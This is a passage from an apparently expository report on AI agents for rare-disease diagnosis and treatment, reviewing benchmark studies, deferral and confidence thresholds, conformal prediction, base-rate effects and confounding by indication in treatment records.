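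More importantly, the physicians saw only the HPO codes, not the patient or the original note, although they could use search engines. The result shows that DeepRare is better than specialists at matching a list of codes to a disease. A specialist in a clinic would also examine the child, ask about relatives and order tests.

Adding gene data raised DeepRare's score from 39.9% on symptoms alone to 69.1% in 168 Xinhua patients with sequenced genes, while Exomiser scored 55.9%. At a second hospital, in Hunan, DeepRare scored 63.6% and Exomiser 58.0% on 162 patients, a difference of only nine patients. Because DeepRare runs Exomiser as one of its tools, these gaps measure what the language model and its searches add to Exomiser.

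Three specialists reviewed 200 of DeepRare's failures. In 41%, the agent had the relevant facts but weighted them wrongly, such as by stressing a nonspecific antibody test over a characteristic enzyme level. In another 38.5%, it chose a disease that closely resembles the right one. Factual mistakes caused only 2.5% of the failures. More searching will do little to prevent the first two kinds of error, though a genetic test can often distinguish two diseases that look the same.

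Ten physicians checked the references DeepRare gave in 180 cases and judged 95.4% of the references reliable and relevant to its conclusions. That is far higher than the rate for the oncology agent described earlier, whose references matched its text about three times in four. But a reference can meet both criteria even when the diagnosis is wrong.

### Reopening unsolved cases in Boston

Every patient in DeepRare's tests already had a diagnosis. Researchers at Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard University and OpenAI instead studied 376 patients whom specialists had failed to diagnose. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes the study, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2026. For each patient, the team gave OpenAI's o3 Deep Research model HPO codes, some clinical notes and a filtered table of gene variants, usually with data from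 both parents. The model searched the literature and proposed an explanation with supporting evidence.

At least two team members then reviewed each proposal. A proposal counted as a diagnosis only after experts had classified the variant as harmful or probably harmful, a certified laboratory had confirmed it, and the clinical team had told the family. Eighteen patients (4.8%) received a diagnosis this way. For one of these patients, the model inferred from a run of poor-quality readings that part of chromosome 22 was missing, although the table did not list the deletion. Follow-up sequencing confirmed the deletion.

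Seven of the 18 diagnoses were rediscoveries, meaning that someone outside the research team had already made them but they were missing from the team's records. They show that the model can reach a correct diagnosis without being given it. The other 11 diagnoses were new, and they covered 2.9% of the patients.

It is unclear how much of even that result is due to the model, because the study had no comparison group. Some of the cases had gone years without review, and in several, public databases had since listed the variant as harmful, so a geneticist with time to look again might have found the same answer. Similar reanalysis studies also report gains below 10% in heavily reviewed cases. The model's clear benefit is that it can keep rereading hundreds of old files, which no center has enough geneticists to do.

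The team didn't count the false leads. Beggs said that the model usually suggests two to six variants per patient, and that perhaps none is right. At that rate, it would have suggested about 750 to 2,250 variants for the 376 patients, or roughly 40 to 125 for each confirmed diagnosis. Expert reviewers can discard many of these quickly, but others need hours of reading. In a clinic without such experts, a wrong lead might result in a needless test or a false diagnosis.

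The model had earlier done much better on solved cases. It gave the right answer in two separate runs for 48 of 51 patients with various conditions and for 45 of 57 with neuromuscular disease, but the team was still using these cases to refine its instructions to the model. The study did not test the stronger models OpenAI has released since o3.

### Why real hospital notes are harder

*MIMIC-RD*, a benchmark from January 2026, reports much less favourable results. Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues sampled 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, used a language model to find mentions of rare diseases in their notes, and had four medical students check each mention, which left 145 patients. The best of five open models, Llama 3.3 70B, named the right disease first for 19% of these patients and included it among ten guesses for 35%.

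These models had no tools and answered from memory after receiving a list of codes, as GPT-4o did when it scored 26% without DeepRare. The lists were also far longer. The notes yielded about 128 codes per patient, while the collections used to test DeepRare averaged between 4 and 19. A hospital discharge summary records all of a patient's problems, including infections, old fractures and the effects of surgery, and most of them are unrelated to the rare disease. DeepRare scored 29% on records from the same hospital, which suggests that tools help with this problem but don't remove it.

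Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, measured how codes other than a disease's textbook signs affect diagnosis. Among patients whose records contained more than four textbook signs of their disease, those signs made up only 14% of the codes that a program had extracted. Using all the codes, Exomiser listed the right disease in its top five for 13% of these patients. When the researchers kept only the textbook signs, the figure rose to 43%. Clinics can't filter records this way, because they would need to know the diagnosis to know which signs to keep.

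Coding also loses information, which is a clear reason to let models read the full notes. Yang and colleagues built RareSeek-R1 on a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It named the right disease first in 68.4% of cases when it read the full notes, but in only 19.2% when it saw just the codes. RaDaR, a smaller model that also reads full notes, shows the same pattern. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that RaDaR's first five suggestions included the right disease for 67% of patients at one Beijing hospital, compared with about 32% for DeepRare, which lost important details in coding.

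Part of that advantage may come from doctors, though. The uncoded clues that RareSeek-R1 relied on included procedures, genetic test results and drugs, such as a medicine for high pressure in the lung's arteries. These appear in a record because a clinician already suspected something, so they are not yet there on the first visit, when the suspicion would be most valuable.

RareSeek-R1's score of 68.4% also comes from 4,306 records covering 75 diseases, or about 57 patients per disease. On a separate set of 147 patients with 109 diseases, it scored 31.2% from the notes alone. Those patients may have been harder to diagnose for other reasons, since all had needed gene sequencing. Still, a model can score well on "rare diseases" by correctly diagnosing the least rare of them, and a hospital that sees only the overall score would not notice this.

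### How doctors do, and the patients nobody suspects

Ordinary doctors are easier to outperform than specialists. In a randomized trial of RaDaR, 76 physicians from neurology, paediatrics and internal medicine each worked through five written cases. They diagnosed about 12% correctly without help, 28.0% with an internet search, and 49.4% with a search plus RaDaR. Doctors and AI models both miss most of the hardest cases. Vanderbilt University Medical Center reports a study of 90 people in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US program for patients whom other doctors could not diagnose. GPT-4o included the eventual diagnosis in its list for 13.3% of them, compared with 5.6% for earlier clinical review.

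These results strengthen the case for releasing agents early if they only suggest diagnoses, because current care, which they would supplement, misses most of these diseases. The results don't support letting an agent act alone, because half of the physicians' answers were wrong even with RaDaR's help.

Most of the delay also occurs before any of these tools would be used. Chen and colleagues traced 113 patients back through their records. RaDaR could have suggested the right disease an average of 1.9 months before the specialist centers suspected it, but the patients had already taken an average of 40 months to reach those centers.

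ThinkRare, at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario, is designed for that earlier period. It uses rules written with experts, not a language model, to search about 300,000 patient charts for children who may have an undiagnosed genetic disease. It prompts the care team to consider a referral but doesn't name the disease. According to the CHEO Research Institute, doctors have referred 41 of the flagged children for genetic testing, and 70% of those with results had a rare disease. *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) reports 21 new diagnoses. A 70% success rate is very high for genetic testing. It also suggests that the rules are strict, and nobody knows how many children they miss.

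Screening a broader group of patients produces more false alarms. RareLens, a system from another Chinese group, screens patients at their first visit. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *RareLens* that the system caught 77.8% of rare disease cases and correctly cleared 93.5% of the others, so 82% of its alarms were correct. But about 27% of the cases in their data were rare diseases. In a clinic where 5% of patients have one, only about 39% of the same system's alarms would be correct.

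### Remedies for scarce data

Retrieval, or looking up information at the time of the case, has the best evidence behind it, but it finds only what someone has already written down. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this limit in *RareCollab* on 119 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network. Their system scores gene, RNA, symptom and database evidence in separate modules, then combines the scores. It ranked the right gene first in 62% of cases. When the researchers removed earlier reports about the patients' specific variants, as if each variant were new to medicine, the figure fell to 39%.

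The same study helps show how much it matters that the models in this literature are old by the time results appear. RareCollab runs on GPT-oss-20B, a small open model. Given only the symptoms and a shortlist of genes, that model ranked the right gene first in 12% of cases, compared with 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A stronger model therefore does much better from memory, but the small model beat both scores when it had good evidence. Developers have since released stronger models than those tested here, so the scores for models without tools, including those in *MIMIC-RD*, probably understate what is possible today, although newer models still can't retrieve case reports for a disease if none have been written.

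An agent can also retrieve information from a knowledge graph, which stores diseases, symptoms, genes and variants as points and the known relations between them as links. The agent follows these links instead of searching loose text. In the 147 patients with 109 diseases, adding a graph raised RareSeek-R1's score from 31.2% to only 33.2% when it had just the notes, but from 57.5% to 77.0% when it also had the gene variants. This is probably because a variant is linked to one gene and so to a handful of diseases, whereas a symptom such as seizures is linked to hundreds.

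Hospitals can also pool their data. Privacy rules often prevent them from sharing records, so they may use federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only its changes to a central server. The server combines these changes, often as an average weighted by each hospital's number of patients, and returns the improved model. Thongprayoon and colleagues warn that results vary when hospitals code the same condition differently. Even pooled data may include too few patients with very rare diseases, since the fifty hospital networks in the earlier example would together see only one patient a year with a disease that affects 1 person in 10 million.

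### Invented patients

The last remedy is to train on invented patients. Developers take the findings that Orphanet or the HPO database lists for a disease, sample a plausible combination, and sometimes add unrelated findings as distractions. For RaDaR, a language model then turned the findings into a written case. RaDaR's training data included 104,666 such patients and 49,170 from published reports.

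In an experiment with a smaller version of the model, training on invented patients alone gave an accuracy of 39.1%, slightly above the 37.6% from real case reports alone. Adding invented patients to real ones raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points for the diseases with the least real data. Accuracy rose slowly with the number of invented patients per disease, *n*. It grew in proportion to *n*^0.082, so doubling *n* raised accuracy by about 6% of its previous value.

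Invented patients are built only from information already in the databases. If the first three recorded patients happened to have a severe form of the disease, every invented patient will have it too. Nearly 2,000 rare diseases are missing from RaDaR's training data because nobody has recorded their symptoms in a form that can be used to build a case.

IBM's Watson for Oncology is the best-known warning about training on invented patients. The system recommended cancer treatments, and hospitals in several countries adopted it in the 2010s. In July 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. According to the documents, IBM and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained the system on small numbers of invented patients, and its advice reflected the preferences of a few specialists for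 each cancer. In one example, it suggested that a lung cancer patient with severe bleeding receive a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. The cancer center said it believed this suggestion was a test and not advice for a real patient.

Training on invented patients is safer for RaDaR, which had to learn to diagnose diseases, than for Watson, which had to learn to recommend treatments. A patient invented from the description of a disease has that disease by definition, so the diagnosis in the training data is as accurate as the description. But an invented patient has no treatment outcome, so the "right" treatment is whatever the person who wrote the case would have chosen. A system trained on such cases learns to repeat that person's choices, including the mistaken ones.

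### Choosing a treatment when there are no trials

A laboratory can often confirm a rare diagnosis within weeks, but no test can confirm that a treatment was the right choice, because nobody sees what would have happened to the patient without it. For common diseases, doctors can rely on trials instead. For a disease with a few dozen known patients, they may have only case reports, experience with related diseases, and reasoning from what the faulty gene does.

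Case reports are weak evidence even when they agree. If all three patients who took a drug improved, the true response rate could still be as low as 37%, since at that rate all three would improve 5% of the time. If none of the three had a serious side effect, the true rate of that side effect could be as high as 63%. Some patients would have improved without the drug, and doctors are more likely to publish a success than a failure. An agent that retrieves such a report may present it as fluently as a guideline based on 10,000 patients, so a safe design would show how many patients each recommendation is based on.

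RareLens includes a module that proposes treatments from a library covering 1,021 diseases, but the evidence in the library is thin. It has one or two real cases for 371 of the diseases and none for the other 650, for which it relies on Orphanet's descriptions. In the RareLens study, Chen and colleagues tested the module on 452 past cases. Its first recommendation was appropriate in 89.8% of them, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5, which OpenAI has since superseded.

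These scores are higher than most of the diagnosis scores, partly because the module already had the diagnosis and partly because several treatments can count as appropriate for one patient. They measure whether recommendations were suitable, not whether patients recovered. The module made about ten recommendations per patient, and 1.8% of them were high-risk, or roughly one for every six patients. Some of these high-risk recommendations may have been justified, since treatments for severe diseases are often dangerous, but a retrospective test can't show which.

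Sometimes a doctor can gather the missing evidence with an N-of-1 trial, in which a single patient alternates between a drug and a placebo and the doctor compares the periods. An agent could help plan the trial and track the results. The method requires a stable disease and a drug whose effects appear quickly and wear off when the patient stops taking it, so it doesn't work for treatments that take years to work or do permanent damage.

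For many rare diseases, the best-established knowledge is about what to avoid, such as valproate for a child with POLG mutations. An agent can apply such a warning without a new trial, but only if it suspects the disease before anyone prescribes the drug.

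## Whether an agent can tell when to defer

An agent that fails to suspect the right disease can still avoid harm if it detects that its answer is unreliable and defers. An agent defers when it withholds its answer or action and either hands the case to a human or asks for further tests. The chest-pain agent described earlier could have deferred by requesting a scan of the aorta instead of drafting an order for a blood thinner.

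Most systems use a threshold to decide when to defer. They compute a confidence score for each answer, such as the probability that a model states for its first diagnosis, and answer only if the score is high enough. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases the agent answers, and should make the remaining answers more accurate. This worked fairly well in the autonomous primary care system discussed earlier, where Sivanathan and colleagues report that the threshold removed 82.1% of the diagnoses that later proved unrelated to the patient's real problem. But those patients each had a single, fairly clear problem. With rare diseases, an agent may produce too few correct answers for any threshold to be useful.

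### A ceiling on accuracy

Deferral selects among the answers an agent has already produced and cannot turn a wrong one into a right one. Suppose an agent sees *N* patients and its first diagnosis is right for a fraction *p* of them, which makes *pN* right answers. It answers a fraction *c* of the cases, or *cN* patients, and defers the rest. The right answers it gives cannot outnumber the right answers it has (*pN*) or the patients it answers (*cN*). Dividing the smaller of these by *cN* gives the ceiling:

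accuracy on answered cases ≤ min(1, *p*/*c*)

If an agent would be right in 4.6% of cases but answers only 10% and defers on the rest, its accuracy on the cases it answers is at most 46%. Of 1,000 patients, it has the right diagnosis for 46 and answers 100. Even if its confidence score is perfect and all 46 are among the 100, the other 54 answers are wrong.

By the same formula, an agent that must be right in half of the cases it answers, while answering a tenth of all cases, needs *p* to be at least 5%. If *p* is 4.6%, the agent can reach 50% only by answering no more than 9.2% of cases. A better confidence score would not raise that limit, so the developer needs a more accurate model, a lower target or an easier task, such as including the right disease in a list of five.

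### Testing the ceiling on rare diseases

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, applied this formula to a public collection of 10,374 patient records, each with HPO codes and a confirmed diagnosis. They sampled 2,000 records and sorted them by how common the disease is. Ultra-rare diseases, defined here as those affecting fewer than 1 person in 100,000, accounted for 939 of the sampled records. Each language model received the patient's codes and returned up to five diagnoses, with a confidence for each.

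| System | Right disease first, less rare | Right disease first, ultra-rare | Ceiling when answering 10% of ultra-rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7.2–40.6% | 0.7–4.6% | 7–46% |
| Five medical models | 35.6–46.9% | 3.6–7.6% | 36–76% |
| DeepSeek-V4, three configurations | 40.5–49.5% | 15.8–22.4% | 100% |
| Exomiser, symptoms only (ranks genes) | 21.2% | 13.3% | 100% |

None of the eight small models could reach 50% accuracy, even when answering only a tenth of the cases. This matters to hospitals because they can run such models on their own computers, without sending records elsewhere. When one right and one wrong answer from Qwen2.5-VL-32B were compared, the model had given the right one higher confidence about 90% of the time. Its accuracy on a tenth of the cases could still be no higher than 43%, and in practice only 16% of its most confident answers were right.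 Llama-3.1-8B gave nearly every answer the same confidence, so the smallest group its score could separate out was 92% of the cases.

The larger DeepSeek models were accurate enough to remove the ceiling, but many of their answers had identical confidence scores, so the results depend on how the researchers broke ties. With the most favourable tie-breaking, about 69% to 79% of the most confident tenth of answers were right. With random tie-breaking, only one of the three configurations reached 50%. A stronger model can therefore make useful deferral possible, but its stated confidence may still be too coarse to rely on. The study did not include the strongest commercial models.

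### Why the gap worked and the top score did not

Exomiser, one of DeepRare's tools, ranked the right gene first for 13.3% of the 939 patients with ultra-rare diseases when given only their symptoms. Jiang and colleagues then selected the tenth of patients with the largest gap between Exomiser's two highest scores. Exomiser ranked the right gene first for 29.0% of this group (uncertainty range 17.7% to 42.7%).

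Selecting patients by the highest score alone did not work. At the top of the scale, 228 patients had the same score, and the accuracy of the selected tenth ranged from 0% to 4.3% depending on which of the tied patients the researchers picked.

The explanation is that each score has two parts. One part, *b*, is the same for every disease on a patient's list and depends on things like how many findings the doctor recorded. The other part, *r*, reflects how well a particular disease fits. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ belong to the two leading candidates, then

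top score = *b* + *r*₁

gap = (*b* + *r*₁) − (*b* + *r*₂) = *r*₁ − *r*₂

A patient with 30 recorded findings might have two leading diseases that score 90 and 89, while a patient with eight findings has two that score 40 and 25. The first patient's diagnosis looks more certain if judged by the top score, although the program can barely distinguish between the two diseases. Using the gap between the two scores instead would rank the second patient's diagnosis as more certain, because the leading disease is well ahead.

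Jiang and colleagues tested this explanation on their own symptom-matching tool because they could recompute its every score. Properties of the list of findings, such as its length, accounted for 92% of the variation in the top score. When they selected a tenth of the patients with ultra-rare conditions by top score, the tool was right for 45.8% of them, compared with 81.0% when they selected by the gap. Subtracting an estimate of the shared part from the top score raised the accuracy of the first method to 80.3%. They tuned the subtraction after seeing the results, but the improvement still supports the explanation.

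Accuracy would probably be lower than 81.0% in real use. A single curator account created 98.7% of the patient records, and the same curator wrote many of the disease profiles that the tool matches them against. When the researchers removed every finding that a patient's own publication supported, accuracy in the selected tenth fell to 12.3%. That correction is probably too harsh, because it also removes genuine signs of disease. On three outside collections with 243 patients who had ultra-rare diseases, the tool ranked the right disease first 23.0% of the time, close to its 25.6% on the original records. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 53.8% across the collections, so a hospital can't assume it will get the average.

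The gap between the leading disease and the runner-up also doesn't show whether the right disease is on the list at all. If a patient has a disease that no database contains, every candidate may fit poorly while one still fits better than the others. Every patient in the rare disease records had a listed disease, so Jiang and colleagues studied this problem with a program that searches scientific abstracts. After they removed some of the relevant abstracts, the gap was the worst of three signals for detecting that no right answer remained. An agent such as DeepRare, which cannot finish without naming a candidate, would need a separate check for whether the right disease is among its candidates.

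Developers can't tell from the scores alone whether the gap or the top score is the better signal of when to defer. Jiang and colleagues proved that two groups of patients can have identical scores and the same overall accuracy even though the gap works better in one group and the top score in the other. Choosing between the signals requires patients with confirmed diagnoses, who are scarce when the disease is ultra-rare.

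### Rare in the population or rare in print

Researchers disagree about why language models do so much worse on ultra-rare diseases. The models learn from text, so the cause may be how little researchers have written about a disease rather than how few people have it. Haichao Chen and colleagues (2026) used published case reports to build RareArena, a test set that includes 49,760 cases of 4,597 rare diseases. Jiang and colleagues report that this team found no decline in accuracy as diseases became rarer. Instead, accuracy rose with the number of mentions of the disease in PubMed, an index of medical papers.

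Jiang and colleagues reply that a test set built from published reports weakens the link between rarity and lack of text, because every disease in it has been written about. When they compared diseases with equal numbers of records in their collection, a rough proxy for how much has been written about each, 95% of the difference in accuracy remained. A second comparison, of only 13 matched pairs of diseases, gave a similar result. They accept that neither study separates the two causes.

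A few well-known diseases account for some of the decline in their data. Neurofibromatosis type 1, which causes tumours along nerves, makes up 405 of the 1,167 less rare cases in the full collection. When the researchers gave each disease equal weight, the small models' typical accuracy on less rare diseases fell from about 40% to about 10%. This made them two to six times as accurate on less rare diseases as on ultra-rare ones, down from about nine to 25 times.

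How an agent should defer depends on whether its errors on rare diseases come from the rarity itself or from a lack of text about them. If rarity is the cause, the agent could look up how common its suggested disease is and defer below a certain level. If lack of text is the cause, the number of published papers on the disease would be a better guide. But both rules examine only the disease the agent suggests, so neither helps if it suggests a common disease for a patient who has a rare one.

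### Guarantees that hold only on average

Conformal prediction seems to avoid these problems because it guarantees a maximum error rate for any model. It produces a set of possible diagnoses instead of one, and the set contains the right diagnosis for at least a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. The developer takes past patients with known diagnoses, records the score the model gave each patient's true disease, and finds a cutoff that about 90% of those scores reach. For each new patient, the system lists every disease whose score reaches the cutoff. An agent could answer when the list is short and defer when it is long.

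The guarantee requires new patients to resemble the past ones, and it applies only to the average patient. Suppose the lists include the right disease for 91% of patients with common diseases, who make up 99% of the total, and for none of the remaining 1%. The overall figure is

0.99 × 0.91 + 0.01 × 0 = 90.09%

The system has met its 90% target but failed every patient in the small group. If those patients' lists are short, the agent will not defer on their cases.

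Researchers have found milder versions of this failure in real data. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that lists for skin images can include melanoma less often than the target and harmless moles more often. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports that, on hospital records from MIMIC-IV, the standard method met its overall target but fell short for several clinically important groups.

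One remedy is a separate cutoff for each group, but this requires enough past patients in each. To guarantee that the list includes the true disease 90% of the time, a group needs at least nine past patients; with fewer, the list must contain every disease. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) tested a more elaborate repair in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. The repair restored the promised coverage for most high-risk groups, but not for the rarest, which had fewer than 20 past patients each.

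Poorly calibrated confidence can make deferral harmful. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which this happened for under-represented conditions, although the average confidence error looked small.

### When an accurate test is usually wrong

A confident positive result can also mislead when a disease is very rare. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a test for it detects 95% of people who have it (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of people who don't (its specificity).

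Among a million people, 100 have the disease and the test detects 95 of them. The other 999,900 are healthy, but the test wrongly flags 1% of them, or 9,999 people. The share of positive results that are right is therefore

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

An agent that made a diagnosis from every positive result would misdiagnose about 105 people for each patient it correctly diagnosed. The specificity would have to be about 99.99% for half of the positives to be correct.

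Deferring to another test works much better here. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, about 90 true positives and 100 false positives remain, so 47% of the remaining positives are correct. Tests that rely on the same symptoms or the same faulty record would do worse, because they tend to be wrong in the same cases.

The share of positives that are correct also depends on how common the disease is among a clinic's patients. If 1 patient in 100 has the disease, as might be the case at a specialist center, 49% of the first test's positives are correct. A threshold that developers set using that center's patients would be far too low for a general practice.

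### How little a clean record proves

A hospital might decide to trust an agent with a rare disease after seeing it succeed several times. If the agent's true failure rate is *f* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For ten cases, this chance falls below 5% only when *f* is above about 26%. Ten successes in a row are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an agent that fails in one case out of four.

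Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence takes 299 cases without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. If a disease affects 1 person in 100,000, a population of about 30 million would include about 299 patients.

Certifying a threshold can take even more patients. Jiang and colleagues estimate that they would need about 2,660 answered cases to certify that their tool is right at least 80% of the time when it answers. Because it answers only a tenth of cases, they would need about 26,600 patients with ultra-rare diseases. They would need so many because the accuracy they observed, 81.0%, is barely above the target. Certifying 70% would take only about 50 answered cases.

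Even these figures are calculated as if the cases were independent, which they are not. A tool that recognises one patient with a particular disease will probably recognise the next one too, so repeated cases of the same disease add little information. Jiang and colleagues estimate that their 939 ultra-rare disease records carry only as much information as 268 to 322 independent ones. When they tested a certification method on diseases missing from its calibration data, the error rate exceeded the certified limit in 11% to 44% of runs.

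Rare diseases make limited autonomy difficult. If a hospital judges the agent on all patients together, it could loosen review after thousands of successes with common diseases, before the agent has seen a single case of most rare ones.

### When part of the history is missing

A clinician with an incomplete history can ask more questions, order a test or send the patient for urgent care as a precaution. *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (Auger and Scott, 2026) tested whether language models become similarly cautious. The study used 1,000 simulated patients, spread evenly over 33 causes of headache and facial pain. A program set the facts of each case using the official diagnostic criteria. A language model then turned these facts into answers to a doctor's questions, in the voice of a patient who might be talkative, anxious or not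 fluent in English.

The complete script covered 40 clinical features. The researchers randomly assigned each transcript to include 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of them. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, read each transcript, listed possible diagnoses and made six decisions about tests, drugs and follow-up. For each test, the models could answer that it was inappropriate to decide.

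With complete histories, GPT-5.2's list of diagnoses included the right one in 97.5% of cases. The model declined to decide about tests in 5.2% of cases with complete histories and 13.8% when only 20% of the information remained. GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 3.5% to 7.2%. GPT-5.2 listed about 5.3 diagnoses on average at both levels of information.

Some of the decisions were dangerous. A lumbar puncture, in which a doctor takes fluid from around the spinal cord, can reveal bleeding around the brain that a scan has missed. For patients with this kind of bleeding who needed the test, both models advised against it every time they had 40% or less of the information, even when their own lists included the bleeding. That result is based on few cases, because only about 30 of the 1,000 patients had this diagnosis. But the models also often advised against the test for meningitis when they had little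 information.

The results for urgent conditions are based on more cases. Auger and Scott counted routine follow-up or self-care as an unsafe recommendation for an emergency that threatened life or sight. With complete histories, GPT-5.2 made unsafe recommendations in 7.0% of emergencies and GPT-5-mini in 9.3%. With 20% of the information, the rates were 42.9% and 54.8%. The models couldn't defer this decision, so these figures measure a lack of caution more than a failure to defer. The models also couldn't ask questions, as an agent in a clinic could, but both could have made the safe choice by recommending urgent review.

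Missing information can also bring back the ceiling on accuracy, by leaving a model with too few right answers to fill the selected group. When Jiang and colleagues removed the most informative 30% of each patient's findings, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, with its reasoning mode off, ranked the right ultra-rare disease first in 5.6% of cases, down from 18.6%. Even if its confidence had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, only 56% of its most confident tenth of answers would have been right. The actual figure was about 21.5%.

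Newer models do not necessarily solve the problem. Mass General Brigham describes a study in which researchers gave 21 models 29 published cases in stages, starting with basic details such as age and symptoms. All the models failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. But they all named the correct final diagnosis in more than 90% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. More recent models generally scored better overall, and the study ended in December 2025, so current models may do better.

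### Real people and missing details

The study of 1,298 UK adults mentioned earlier, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), shows where information gets lost in a real conversation. Participants read scenarios about everyday medical problems and had to name the relevant conditions and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, usually an internet search.

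The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but the participants who used them did so in less than 34.5%. The rate fell because the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of cases when talking with participants, and because many participants did not use one that the model had mentioned. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of participants who used the models of naming a relevant condition. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, and were right about 43% of the time.

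The researchers also read 30 conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out important details, and those details emerged later in only seven of the 16. A model that detected the omission could have prompted the participant for them. Two other participants described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

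These were 2024 models in an ordinary chat window, and the participants were imagining an illness. The later study of 13,917 people showed that agents do much better when they interview people systematically. But telling a model to ask more questions is not enough. Sivanathan and colleagues cite an experiment in which this lowered diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%.

Bean and colleagues also repeated their experiment with simulated participants, who named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. A simulation such as Auger and Scott's can therefore reveal a dangerous failure, but not how often real patients would encounter it.

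### What happens to the deferred cases

Deferral protects a patient only if the person who receives the case handles it well. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when an AI system withheld its prediction than when they had no AI at all. The clinicians apparently took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. An agent that defers should therefore state that it has not ruled anything out, instead of showing nothing.

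Deferral is also much more common for some groups of patients than for others. In Jiang and colleagues' test, their tool marked its first diagnosis as reliable for none of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, but for 24.6% of those with more than 15. Patients at a first visit often have few recorded findings, and so do patients of general practitioners, who rarely code symptoms in detail. Yet the tool was right almost as often for patients with one or two findings (19.4%) as for those with eight to eleven (24.0%).

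## Learning treatment from records when sicker patients get more treatment

After a diagnosis, an agent may have to recommend a treatment. Its developers can look for the best one in old hospital records, which show what treatment thousands of patients received and whether they survived. But doctors usually gave more treatment to sicker patients, who were more likely to die, so a helpful treatment can look deadly, a problem called confounding by indication.

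Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients with the same infection, half of them severely ill. Its doctors gave a strong drug to most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones.

| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 240 of 800 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Mild | 10 of 200 (5%) | 64 of 800 (8%) |
| All | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 144 of 1,000 (14.4%) |

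The drug lowers the death rate in both severity groups, yet 25% of the treated patients died, compared with 14.4% of the untreated. This is because 80% of the treated patients were severely ill, compared with 20% of the untreated. An agent that compared only the total death rates would advise against a drug that saves lives.

Adjustment corrects this. The analyst finds the death rate within each severity group, then averages the groups according to their share of all patients, which here is half each:

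everyone treated: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

nobody treated: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 8% = 24%

The drug prevents 6.5 deaths per 100 patients, although it appears to cause 10.6 when the totals are compared. These figures are averages. It is harder to determine whether the drug would have saved a particular patient, a question that courts also struggle with.

The adjustment is valid only if treated and untreated patients of the same severity are alike in everything else that affects survival. Each severity group must also include both treated and untreated patients. If doctors had treated every severe case, the records would not show how severe cases fare without the drug.

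### When nobody recorded how sick the patient was

If the hospital never recorded severity, only the bottom row of the table remains. A hospital that decided who got the drug by coin toss could produce the same row, and there the drug really would be killing patients. The row alone cannot distinguish the two hospitals, and a million more patients would only make the misleading percentages more precise. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove more generally, in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, that once a dataset has merged patients whom an evaluation needs to tell apart, more data of the same kind cannot separate them.

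Adjusting for severity can still give the wrong answer if severity is recorded inaccurately. Suppose the hospital did record severity, but the label is wrong for one patient in five, regardless of treatment and outcome. Adjusting for this label gives a death rate of 23.0% with the drug and 16.9% without it, so the drug still looks harmful. A developer who has made this adjustment may wrongly believe the problem is solved.

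Outcomes can also be missing from the records. If 20 of 100 treated patients get worse and half of those 20 never come back, the records show 10 of 90 getting worse, or 11% instead of 20%. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, try to recover missing outcomes from the patient's next recorded condition, such as later laboratory results. This works only if the later results closely reflect the missing outcome.

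### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, they gave the patient who died the higher risk 86% of the time on one dataset, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another system in the project, which produced readable rules, had learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

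The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule was therefore accurate for patients who would receive that care. But a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would have sent some patients with asthma home, where their risk was much higher.

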